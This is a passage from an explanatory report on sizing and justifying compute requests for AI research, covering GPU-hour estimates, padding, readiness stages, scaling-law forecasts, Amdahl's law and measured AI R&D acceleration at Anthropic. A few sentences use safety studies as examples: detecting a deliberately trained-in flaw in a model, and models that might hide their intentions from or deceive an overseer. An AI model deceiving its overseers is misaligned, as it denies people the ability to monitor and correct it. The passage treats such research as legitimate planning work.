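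Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model generates 10 billion tokens and then trains on all of them. Training at 40% of peak takes about 300 GPU-hours, and generation at only 5% of peak takes nearly 800. A team that relied on the formula would request 300 hours but need almost 1,100, not counting time on the computers that score the attempts.

If a project mostly involves running a finished model, such as testing it on thousands of prompts, the team should measure how many tokens per second the model processes on the intended machine, using prompts and answers of realistic length. Long chains of reasoning can make one answer take a hundred times as much compute as another, so the average from a few short questions is a poor guide.

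### When the number of runs depends on the results

Safety studies often can't list their runs in advance, because what the team does next depends on what it finds. They can still set limits and explain them. Suppose a team wants to know whether interpretability methods can detect a flaw that the team has deliberately trained into a model. With invented figures, the plan might be:

1. Train 10 small models with the flaw, at 20 GPU-hours each, for a total of 200.
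2. Try up to 60 variations of the detection methods, at 15 GPU-hours each, for a total of 900.
3. If a method finds the flaw in at least eight of the 10 models, repeat the test on six large models at 850 GPU-hours each, for a total of 5,100.

The team's working time can set the limit of 60. Two researchers who can each test and analyse three variations a week will finish 60 in ten weeks, and more compute wouldn't help them unless they automated the analysis.

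This study can use at most 6,200 GPU-hours. If the team thinks it has a 40% chance of reaching the third step, it should expect to use 1,100 plus 40% of 5,100, or 3,140. A programme could award the first 1,100 immediately and the rest when the team reports a result. With 20 such studies, it would expect to supply about 63,000 hours, whereas reserving the maximum for every team would require 124,000. The programme would need some spare capacity in case more studies succeeded than expected.

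Existing procedures allow for some of this. NAIRR recipients can request a supplement to their allocation, though this resembles a new application and could leave the team waiting between the second and third steps. INCITE applicants can list exploratory runs separately from large production runs and record which milestones depend on others. But Berrill and colleagues warn that reviewers have marked down proposals that lacked a well-thought-out plan for using the time. A fixed list of runs can look better planned than an honest range, so safety teams need to show that their range comes from a plan with clear stopping points.

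### Padding

Padding means requesting more hours than the plan needs, usually because the team expects a cut. It is unclear how common this is, but high demand gives teams a reason to do it. For 2026, requests for time on Frontier came to about 2.2 times the supply. If INCITE had cut every request by the same proportion, a team that needed 700,000 node-hours would have had to request 1.54 million to get them, because a request for 700,000 would have yielded only about 318,000. If every team padded its request this way, demand would rise to 4.8 times supply. The teams that padded would receive no more than if no one had, and a team that still requested only the 700,000 it needed would receive about 145,000.

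INCITE's committee instead considers what each team could achieve with fewer hours. Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to tie their runs to milestones so that the committee can keep as many milestones as possible when it cuts hours. The committee can most easily cut hours that aren't tied to a milestone.

A request can legitimately include a stated allowance for failures, and the NAIRR Pilot tells applicants that reviewers expect one. But a team can accidentally count failures twice by basing its estimate on everything an earlier project used, including failed runs, and then adding 30%. If the true overhead is 30%, the request comes to 1.69 times the compute needed without failures, instead of 1.3 times.

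Reviewers can find the cruder kinds of padding by multiplying the number of planned runs by the nodes and hours each one needs. The Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information* for its ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge requires teams to list their planned runs, give the nodes and time for each, and explain how they made their measurements. If a team plans 20 runs on 500 nodes for 24 hours each, it needs 240,000 node-hours, so a request for 400,000 would include 160,000 that the plan doesn't account for.

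Reviewers can also use the training formula to work out the efficiency a request assumes. If a team requests 236,000 H100-hours for the single 7-billion-parameter run above, it is assuming that its program will reach only 10% of the processors' peak speed. Either the program is very slow or the request is about four times too large, and either way the reviewer should question it before approving the hours.

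Evaluators can also compare a request with the team's other requests and its past use. The Department of Energy asks about any other computing time that supports the project, which should expose a team requesting the same runs twice. At renewal, NJIT checks whether the team's progress is consistent with the resources it used, and a team that left many hours unused will find it harder to justify the same amount again. Size limits are a much less precise check, because a small request can contain as high a proportion of padding as a large one. The application form in NERSC's *ERCAP 2026*, for example, displays an alert only when a request exceeds 10% of the relevant programme's pool.

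Padding is hardest to detect in the number of runs, because nobody can prove that a search needs 60 runs and not 100. A reviewer can still ask what the team expects to learn from the last 40. Reviewers should also question the size of each run. INCITE asks its panellists whether applicants have justified the resolution of their simulations, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the size of the model. With 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the 59,000-hour run would take about 8,400 hours on the same data. If the smaller model could answer the research question, six-sevenths of the hours are unnecessary, even though the arithmetic is correct. A safety team may need the larger model because some behaviours appear only in larger models, but it should support that claim with results from the sizes it has already tried.

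## Stages of readiness

A team can estimate its compute hours carefully and still not be ready to start using them, so programmes often test readiness by giving teams a small allocation before they apply for a large one.

### Four kinds of readiness

Code is ready when it runs correctly on the chosen machine at roughly the requested scale. The University of Stuttgart tells its researchers that a EuroHPC proposal requires detailed knowledge of how well each algorithm runs in parallel, how much data the nodes exchange, and how much memory and disk space the program needs. A team that has run its program only on one workstation can't supply these numbers.

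Data are ready when the team has the files, permission to use them and a way to get them onto the machine. Michael and Middelkoop tell NAIRR applicants to declare proprietary datasets and personal health information, either of which could rule out some machines.

A team is ready when people with the right experience have time to do the work. ACCESS, which allocates time on NSF-funded computers across the United States, asks its reviewers to consider whether a project's grants pay for enough people to finish it.

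The research idea is ready when small experiments give some reason to think that a large one would answer the question. This is harder to check than whether the code, data and staff are ready. A safety team could have fast code, clean data and three engineers waiting to start, but still have a method for detecting deception that has never worked on any model.

Technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed, measure how close a technology is to practical use, rather than whether a project is ready to run on a supercomputer. They range from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology has worked in real operation). An interpretability project at level 2 may be completely ready for a supercomputer, while a company with a level 9 product may be unready because its code has never run on AMD processors.

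Application forms add to the confusion over the word "readiness". The Czech national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations, gives 0 to 5 points for "computational readiness" in its *Evaluation guidelines for institutional and community access applications*. This score covers the estimate of hours, the choice of software and the plan for later years. The centre scores "institutional readiness" separately, which includes how fairly an institution would divide the hours among its researchers.

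### Small allocations before large ones

The table shows the stages that four programmes offer. The EuroHPC sizes are those IT4Innovations listed in autumn 2025, and they vary by machine.

| Stage | Size | Duration | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Benchmark | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
| EuroHPC Development | 800 to 4,500 node-hours | 6 to 12 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
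| EuroHPC Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3 to 12 months | 2 weeks |
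| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped, on one resource | Up to 3 months | 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Length of the grant, or 12 months | 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | As for Explore | 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3 million credits | As for Explore | 2 weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | No general limit | 12 months | Two rounds a year |
| Argonne APEX | 250,000 node-hours a year on Aurora, or 25,000 on Polaris | 2 years, with a review after one | 1 month |

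EuroHPC's Benchmark access is for measuring how a program performs on a particular machine. EuroHPC JU (2025) expects teams to put the results in a later proposal for Regular or Extreme Scale access. EuroHPC awards hours in order of arrival until the monthly quota runs out, so even a good request can fail. Development access gives teams longer to write and improve their code.

Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale are for companies. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff check only whether a Playground application is eligible and technically sound, and they don't compare it with others. Fast Lane works much the same way but is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. Of the three, only Large Scale is competitive, and experts judge its applications on innovation and impact.

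A NAIRR Start-Up request consists of an online form and an optional one-page explanation. Michael and Middelkoop suggest using the award to run the same computation on several sizes of dataset or model, separately for each method, then extrapolating from the results to estimate the full request. Such tests would have fixed the weak request for 18,000 node-hours.

ACCESS requires more paperwork for larger compute requests. An Explore request needs only an abstract, a Discover request needs one page, and an Accelerate request needs three to five pages. According to guidance for users of Jetstream2, one of the systems ACCESS allocates, a Maximize request should include a main document of up to 10 pages and separate evidence of how well the code performs and scales.

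ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* equates one credit with about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and a GPU-hour requires more. If a GPU-hour required 50 credits (an invented rate), the Explore limit would cover 8,000 GPU-hours and the Accelerate limit 60,000. In the three lower tiers, teams get at most half the limit at first and the rest after submitting a progress report of no more than three pages. A team that uses up its credits in one tier can apply to move to the next, and ACCESS subtracts the credits the team has already used from the new limit.

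Argonne's AI for Science programme, called APEX, is a much larger first step. ALCF's *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)* gives the programme's goal as preparing projects to apply to INCITE or ALCC, the Department of Energy's other large programme. Besides computing time, each team gets the help of an Argonne staff member and an Argonne-funded postdoctoral researcher. ALCF's *APEX Proposal Requirements and Submissions Instructions* describes the hours as "start-up levels", but at six GPUs per node, the annual limit on Aurora comes to 1.5 million GPU-hours. That is more than the largest award in UKRI's call, but it is small relative to INCITE, where the usual minimum is twice as large.

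### Predicting a large training run

Teams use most of these small allocations to test whether their code works. A team that wants to train a large model can also test its idea by first training a series of small models and predicting from their results how good the large one will be.

The usual measure is loss, which for a language model shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a regular curve:

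loss ≈ floor + k ÷ Cᵍ

C is the compute, and the floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the team used. The team estimates the floor, k and g from its small runs. Subtracting the floor from the loss turns the curve into a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase.

The 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 59,000 GPU-hours. The team could plan five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The losses here are invented but realistic, and the hours are based on the same efficiency at every size.

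| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 20 billion | 5.9 | 3.05, measured |
| 220 million | 63 billion | 59 | 2.65, measured |
| 700 million | 200 billion | 590 | 2.37, measured |
| 2.2 billion | 630 billion | 5,900 | 2.17, predicted |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 59,000 | 2.04, predicted |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the next by 0.28, which is 70% as much. On this kind of curve the ratio stays the same, so the next two drops should be about 0.20 and 0.14. The floor works out at about 1.72.

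Before training the 2.2-billion-parameter model, the team writes down that it will go ahead with the full run only if the loss is within 0.02 of the prediction. A loss of 2.18 passes, but 2.25 means something has gone wrong, perhaps in the data or the training settings. If losses kept flattening at the rate implied by 2.25, the full run would reach only about 2.20, worse than the team expected from a run a tenth of the size.

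The intermediate test matters because extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third model had scored 2.38 instead of 2.37, the prediction for the full run would have been about 2.08 instead of 2.04. Real teams therefore fit the curve to many more than three runs.

OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded European project whose members include supercomputing centres, has published this kind of work. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) compares two formulas and tests both on a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was left out of the fitting. The standard formula adds separate terms for model size and amount of data. The researchers found that the two effects weren't fully separate, and that a formula that let them interact fitted better, particularly at the extremes of the range. This makes it harder to plan a large run, which lies beyond that range.

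The most encouraging results come from a particle physics project. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then tested it on five more models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. In the example above, an error of 0.66% would be about 0.01, small enough for the test to work. But by the previous section's arithmetic, even the largest of these models needed only about 240 H100-hours, so the result supports extrapolating a hundredfold but doesn't show that the same curve holds for runs hundreds of times larger.

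Other results are less reassuring. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a curve to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict models up to 20 times larger, including some that were trained on the same data many times. The typical error rose from about 5% on the original models to about 8% on the larger ones. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, but 8% of 2.04 is 0.16, more than the entire improvement our team expects from its last tenfold increase in compute. The team couldn't use a prediction this rough to judge whether the full run was worthwhile.

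Predictions can also be too pessimistic, in which case a faulty run could match the prediction and pass. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) reports that predicted losses tended to be too high at the largest size tested, about 1.07 billion parameters, partly because the standard formula also overestimated loss there.

The best-known failure concerned how to divide extra compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a team with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later researchers traced the disagreement to the small scale of some of the experiments, and a survey found published curves hard to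 reproduce and unreliable when they came from small models.

A reviewer should give most weight to a prediction that the team made from its own data and program, before training the model that tested it. Following a published curve is weaker evidence. For example, Data Phoenix describes an earlier EU competition that offered 2 million GPU-hours to teams that could plan a model of at least 30 billion parameters according to "state-of-the-art scaling laws". A team could meet that condition by calculating from published results, without training a model of its own.

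### What the small runs are worth

The four smaller runs in the example use about 6,550 GPU-hours, or 11% of the full run. If they expose every hidden fault that would ruin the full run, they save compute on average when the chance of such a fault is above 11%. If they expose only half, the chance has to be above 22%. Even a 22% risk seems plausible for a team using a new dataset or an untried training method. A team repeating a recipe that has worked twice before probably faces a lower risk and could reasonably skip most of the small runs.

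The three smallest runs use 655 GPU-hours and may be enough to reveal corrupted data, so a programme doesn't have to commit all 6,550 GPU-hours at once. On a machine with four GPUs per node, the whole series would take about 1,640 node-hours, well within EuroHPC's range for Development access.

Stages also help when a foundation provides the money, and some safety funders make small first grants for similar reasons. But a first stage is of limited use if nothing follows it. At a public information session that FedScoop covered, Ellen Zegura of NSF argued that researchers need machines "in shooting distance" of the largest ones, because otherwise they have no way to scale up an idea they have tested.

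### Delay, experience and effects of scale

The extra time can be much longer than the tests. IT4Innovations lists two deadlines for EuroHPC's Regular access in 2026, 30 March and 4 September. A team that applies for Benchmark access on 1 February, gets it three weeks later and tests for six weeks would finish in early April, just too late for the first deadline. If it then applied in September, it might not hear back until January 2027, 48 weeks after its Benchmark application, although testing took only six weeks.

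Most of this delay comes from scheduling, so a programme can remove it without giving up stages. A company that starts with Playground access could do the same six weeks of tests and have a decision on Large Scale access about 11 weeks after its first application, because EuroHPC JU considers those requests twice a month. University researchers can't use that route. ACCESS usually decides within two weeks whether to release the second half of a team's credits, and a team can avoid interrupting its work by reporting before the first half runs out. A programme could also approve both stages at the start, with the second depending on a result the team specifies in advance.

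Experienced teams have an advantage at every stage because they already have measurements, working code and people who know the machines. ACCESS lets researchers apply at any tier, so well-prepared teams can skip the lower ones, and working through them mainly delays newcomers. Some rules widen the gap by favoring teams with funding. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives projects that already have EU research funding priority in the AI for Science mode without further evaluation. APEX won't consider teams without current or expected funding.

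Newcomers would do worse if they could compete only for large awards, because they would have no measurements to show. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects at ACCESS, and the postdoctoral researcher that Argonne provides helps groups without their own specialist. The small stages reduce the advantage of experience only if reviewers at the next stage accept good test results in place of a long record. The NAIRR Pilot still looks for experience at a similar scale, which a three-month Start-Up award may not provide.

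Effects that appear only at large scale are a more serious problem for safety research. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A small model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts, and a larger one that succeeds 90% of the time completes it in 35%. A team that tested only the small model might conclude that the behaviour didn't exist. Similarly, small models may be unable to hide their intentions from an overseer, and a programme that required them to do so before granting compute to study the behaviour would reject the project for the wrong reason.

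In the ten-step case, the team can measure success at each step, which improves gradually and gives them something to predict from a small run. Loss may also help, since *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, regardless of how the researchers had trained them. But this finding is about ability, and a model that can deceive an overseer won't necessarily do so.

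For behaviour of that kind, a better first stage is a test on a large model that someone else has already trained and published. If no suitable published model exists, the programme can still require the code, data and team to be ready, while accepting that the idea itself may fail.

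## Expected speed-up of the program and of the research

Extra compute can shorten a program's running time, the time a project takes, or both. A team can measure its program's parallel speed-up in a few days on a small test allocation, but it has to estimate the research speed-up, and a realistic estimate is usually much lower than the program's speed-up.

### How a program scales

If a program takes 100 hours on one processor and 2 hours on 64, its parallel speed-up is 50. Dividing that by the number of processors gives the parallel efficiency, here 78%. The processors spend the other 22% of their time waiting, exchanging data or repeating work.

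Some waiting is unavoidable because parts of most programs have to run one step after another. Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl in 1967, gives the best speed-up such a program can reach:

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

N is the number of processors and s is the serial share, the fraction of the one-processor running time that extra processors can't shorten. The table applies the formula to a program that takes 1,000 hours on one processor and has a serial share of 1%.

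| Processors | Speed-up | Efficiency | Hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.9 | 87% | 71.9 | 1,150 |
| 64 | 39.3 | 61% | 25.5 | 1,630 |
| 256 | 72.1 | 28% | 13.9 | 3,550 |
| 1,024 | 91.2 | 9% | 11.0 | 11,230 |

Going from 64 processors to 1,024 saves 14.5 hours and uses 9,600 more processor-hours. No number of processors will make the program more than 100 times faster.

The table describes strong scaling, in which the problem stays the same size as the team adds processors. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows with the number of nodes, so each node has the same amount of work. Suppose one node finishes a problem in 100 seconds, and 256 nodes finish a problem 256 times larger in 110 seconds. The efficiency is 91%, and the 256 nodes do about 233 times as much work per second as one. Efficiency is usually higher in weak scaling than in strong scaling because the serial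 part often stays about the same size while the rest of the problem grows.

Tests on a few GPUs can make strong scaling look better than it is. In the NAIRR Pilot's example, two GPUs processed 30 samples a second compared with 17 for one, an efficiency of 88%. If serial work caused the whole shortfall, the serial share would be 13% under Amdahl's law. Eight GPUs would then be only 4.1 times faster than one, and no number of GPUs could be more than 7.5 times faster. The real cause may be communication between the GPUs, which doesn't follow Amdahl's law, so a team that wants eight GPUs should test on eight.

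Weak scaling results can overstate how much sooner AI training will finish. When a team adds GPUs and keeps the work on each one constant, every training step uses a larger batch of examples. Beyond a certain size, larger batches barely improve the adjustment the program makes to the model. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, models the number of steps needed as proportional to 1 + C/B, where B is the batch size and C is a critical size that depends on the task. A team that goes from B = C to B = 4C with four times the GPUs may process four times as many examples per second. But the number of steps falls only from 2 units to 1.25, so training is 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as many GPU-hours.

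### INCITE's technical assessment

INCITE accepts either strong or weak scaling tests if applicants explain how the tests apply to the planned work. AI teams that use weak scaling to make training converge better must also justify the scientific impact of the improvement and, if necessary, address the difficulty of choosing training settings at large scale.

The tests must use the program that the team will run for its research, on problems like the ones it will study. They must also time all reading and writing of files, because this can greatly change the result. For example, a program might calculate for 100 seconds on one node and then take 5 seconds to write its results. If 100 nodes cut the calculation to 1 second but writing still takes 5, the real speed-up is 105/6, or 17.5, while a team that timed only the calculation would report 100.

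INCITE also asks how well the program uses a single node, what share of peak speed it reaches where relevant, and why it leaves any GPUs idle. AI teams may support their case with measurements of GPU use, network traffic or power. Applicants can present results in a table or a graph, preferably one with a logarithmic scale. A table is easier to judge, because on a logarithmic graph running from 1 to 1,000 nodes, a program at half the ideal speed sits only a tenth of the graph's height below the ideal line.

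Computing experts then answer a questionnaire. They record whether production runs, singly or as an ensemble, will use 20% or more of the system, and what the team has already done to improve efficiency, scaling and file handling. They also check whether someone on the team is responsible for the program's performance and how soon production runs could begin. INCITE defines five ratings:

- Ready means the program already runs efficiently at scale on the requested machine and can start immediately.
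- Mostly Ready means reviewers are highly confident that it can do so within a month.
- Approaching Ready means several minor technical problems, which the team can fix in less than three months with normal support.
- Less Than Ready means significant problems that will take at least six months, or doubts about whether the work needs the machine.
- Not Ready means the program can't run efficiently at scale, the work doesn't need the machine, or the team has supplied too little evidence.

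A project that needs four months falls between two definitions, so the reviewer has to choose one. The questionnaire also sets no minimum efficiency, and using a large part of the machine doesn't show that a program is efficient. A program with 1% serial work would run about 95 times faster on 2,000 nodes than on one. Using 2,000 nodes would put it past the 20% mark on Frontier, but it would waste about 95% of their capacity. An ensemble of 2,000 independent one-node runs would occupy the same nodes and waste very little capacity.

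### Model FLOP utilisation

Teams that train large models often have no one-processor time to compare with, because even a model with 7 billion parameters can need more memory for training than the 80 gigabytes an H100 usually has. These teams therefore report model FLOP utilisation, which they can calculate from the measured training speed:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (GPUs × peak operations per second)

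If 512 H100s train that model on 4.8 million tokens a second, utilisation is 40%. At 2.4 million tokens a second, it would be 20%, and the run would need twice as many GPU-hours.

This measure also identifies programs that scale well because they are slow to begin with. A program that reaches 10% of peak on one GPU and keeps 95% of that efficiency on 512 GPUs scales better than one that starts at 50% and keeps 80%, but the second program does more than four times as much work on the 512 GPUs.

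"GPU utilisation" has a similar name but is a much weaker measure. In monitoring tools, it usually means the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all, which can be 100% when the program does a tenth of the arithmetic the chip could do. When working out the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity used, some teams also count calculations that the program repeats to save memory. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the work from about 6 operations per parameter and token to 8, so a true 40% would appear as 53%.

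Neither measure depends on whether the experiment is worth running. A program trains a model just as quickly when the data is mislabelled or the study lacks a comparison model it needs. A wasteful run can also have higher utilisation, because larger models tend to keep GPUs busier. Suppose a team could answer its question with a 1-billion-parameter model at 35% utilisation but trains a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data at 45%. The larger run uses over five times as many GPU-hours. Conversely, a useful interpretability program may have low utilisation because it stops to save a model's internal calculations.

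### From the program to the project

Amdahl's law also works for a whole project if s is the share of the schedule that the grant won't shorten. Suppose a project would take 12 months, and waiting for compute, including queues and running time, takes 60% of that. If the grant makes that part five times faster, the research speed-up is:

1/(0.4 + 0.6/5) = 1.92

The project takes 6.2 months instead of 12. With unlimited compute it would still take 4.8 months, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 2.5. The speed-up depends heavily on the share of time spent waiting, as these invented projects show.

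| Project | Time waiting for compute | Speed-up if waiting is 5 times shorter | Speed-up with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run with little analysis | 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| A series of medium-sized experiments | 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Interpretability work in which two people inspect every result | 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| A study that waits for volunteers to label data | 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 |

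For the interpretability team, a third researcher would probably help more than any number of GPUs. The labelling study needs more volunteers.

A shortage of ideas is harder to put in the table. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, a team will need to try 50 on average to find one that works. If the team thinks of one idea a week, the search will take about a year, and a machine that can test ten a week won't shorten it much.

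More GPUs don't shorten the waiting in proportion either. Suppose the 60% is all running time, and the team moves the program with 1% serial work from 64 processors to 1,024. With 16 times the processors, the program runs only 2.3 times faster, and the project goes about 1.5 times faster.

Researchers can do other work while they wait, which reduces the speed-up. If they did 3 months of necessary analysis during the 7.2 months of waiting in the 12-month project, cutting the wait to 1.44 months leaves 1.56 months of analysis to do outside the waiting time. The project then takes 7.8 months, and the speed-up drops from 1.9 to 1.5. If the team instead sits idle for three months while a programme considers its request, the original 6.2-month estimate rises to 9.2 months and the speed-up is 1.3. A team with other useful work to do in those months loses less.

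All this assumes that the project would eventually finish without the grant. If it wouldn't, there is no speed-up to calculate, and the applicant should argue instead that the project needs the grant.

### Whether compute limits research

Survey results on how much compute limits research vary with the respondents and the method. Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023) and found that they generally considered talent a more important constraint than compute. The report appeared five months after ChatGPT, so it is probably a poor guide to demand today. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about their computing resources for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or less out of 5, and most had no budget for cloud computing. But respondents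 could report dissatisfaction without having to give anything up for more compute, and neither survey measured how much research the lack of compute delayed.

Khandelwal and colleagues also showed that better engineering can replace some compute. Pythia's developers originally trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal's team found that they could reproduce the training on four GPUs in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. This used over 60% less compute, but training took six times as long.

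Studies of publications measure research output but can't easily isolate the effect of compute. Amy Apon and colleagues (2015) compared American universities with and without their own supercomputers. Those with supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology, but not in computer science. The data come from before deep learning became dominant in that field. Yuexing Hao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models and surveyed 229 first authors, and found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations. Strong teams attract both GPUs and citations, so the GPUs may have contributed much less than the correlation suggests.

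INCITE could use its own records to come much closer to measuring what the compute contributed. It rejected roughly 50 meritorious proposals for 2026, and it could compare what those teams publish with what the teams that only just succeeded publish.

Economists have tried to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of the two, with an elasticity of substitution that describes how well one makes up for a shortage of the other. They are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case research effort has a ceiling when either stays fixed. At 0.5, the formula for research effort becomes Amdahl's law.

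How much an applicant gains from more compute depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between people and compute. If the two are weighted equally and a team of fixed size receives ten times the compute, an elasticity of 0.5 raises its research effort to 1.8 times the original level, and no amount of compute could more than double it. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase in compute raises research effort to 4.3 times the original level.

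Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The other version counts experiments near the size of the companies' largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still shifted spending from staff to compute, as one would expect if they needed the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the economic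 model doesn't allow negative values. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data support neither version well. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, it could distort both estimates. The assumption is a particular problem for the version based on experiments, because it implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. Headcounts also include staff who do no research.

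A year later, both economists and seven co-authors called these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes giving teams inside AI companies random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, it also suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A compute programme could ask applicants the same three questions. A team that expects 1.1 times the progress from doubling its researchers and 1.7 times from doubling its compute has at least identified compute as its constraint, and reviewers can ask for the records behind its answer.

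The speed-up can also be estimated roughly from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of the cost indicates how much research effort rises when that input increases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the rest were all compute, doubling compute would raise research effort by about 59%, and doubling staff would raise it by 26%. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, and they don't apply to a university lab, which can't freely spend salary money on GPUs.

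AI systems now do some of the labour themselves, which makes the question more urgent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful these systems would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same result from less compute. By their rough calibration, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and even that works out at about 9% per point over 16 points. They expect the figure to rise, but they list a shortage of experimental compute among the best reasons to doubt that acceleration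 would sustain itself. Their model leaves out that shortage, so its results describe only when AI can replace human thinking, and an accelerating lab could still run out of compute for experiments.

### Anthropic's fiftyfold and twofold figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published both unusually large and unusually modest figures for its own speed-up. It tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

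The 52-fold speed-up is for the program, and it depends heavily on how slow the original code was. If Claude didn't reduce the number of calculations, that code must have used less than 2% of the hardware's peak speed. Under the same condition, a program already running at 40% of peak could become at most 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up and considers the comparison between models more informative.

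Even a real fiftyfold gain might speed up a project only slightly. If running the training code takes 10% of the schedule, making it 52 times faster makes the whole project only 1.11 times faster. Anthropic describes the same effect among its own engineers, who merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was one of the outside evaluators. It had access to the model for ten working days and gave it five test tasks.

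METR had already begun a separate study with much deeper access, examining internal data and interviewing staff from mid-August to late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, gives a higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's overall estimate at about 2, possibly from 1.3 to 3, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

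These figures conflict less than they seem to. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8, just under the system card's threshold of two. METR also counted unreleased models, which raised its estimate. Still, the true figure could be above or below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

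The staff's own estimates were far higher. Those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Amdahl's law, speeding up half the work twelvefold and not the rest would give an overall speed-up of 1.8, so both numbers could be right. But the staff gave their estimates in informal Slack polls, which Infobae reports METR treated as very weak evidence.

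Gains are hard to attribute even with this much data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog forecastingaifutures, quotes Anthropic as attributing the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research, although that model had also jumped ahead of the trend. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who works there, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

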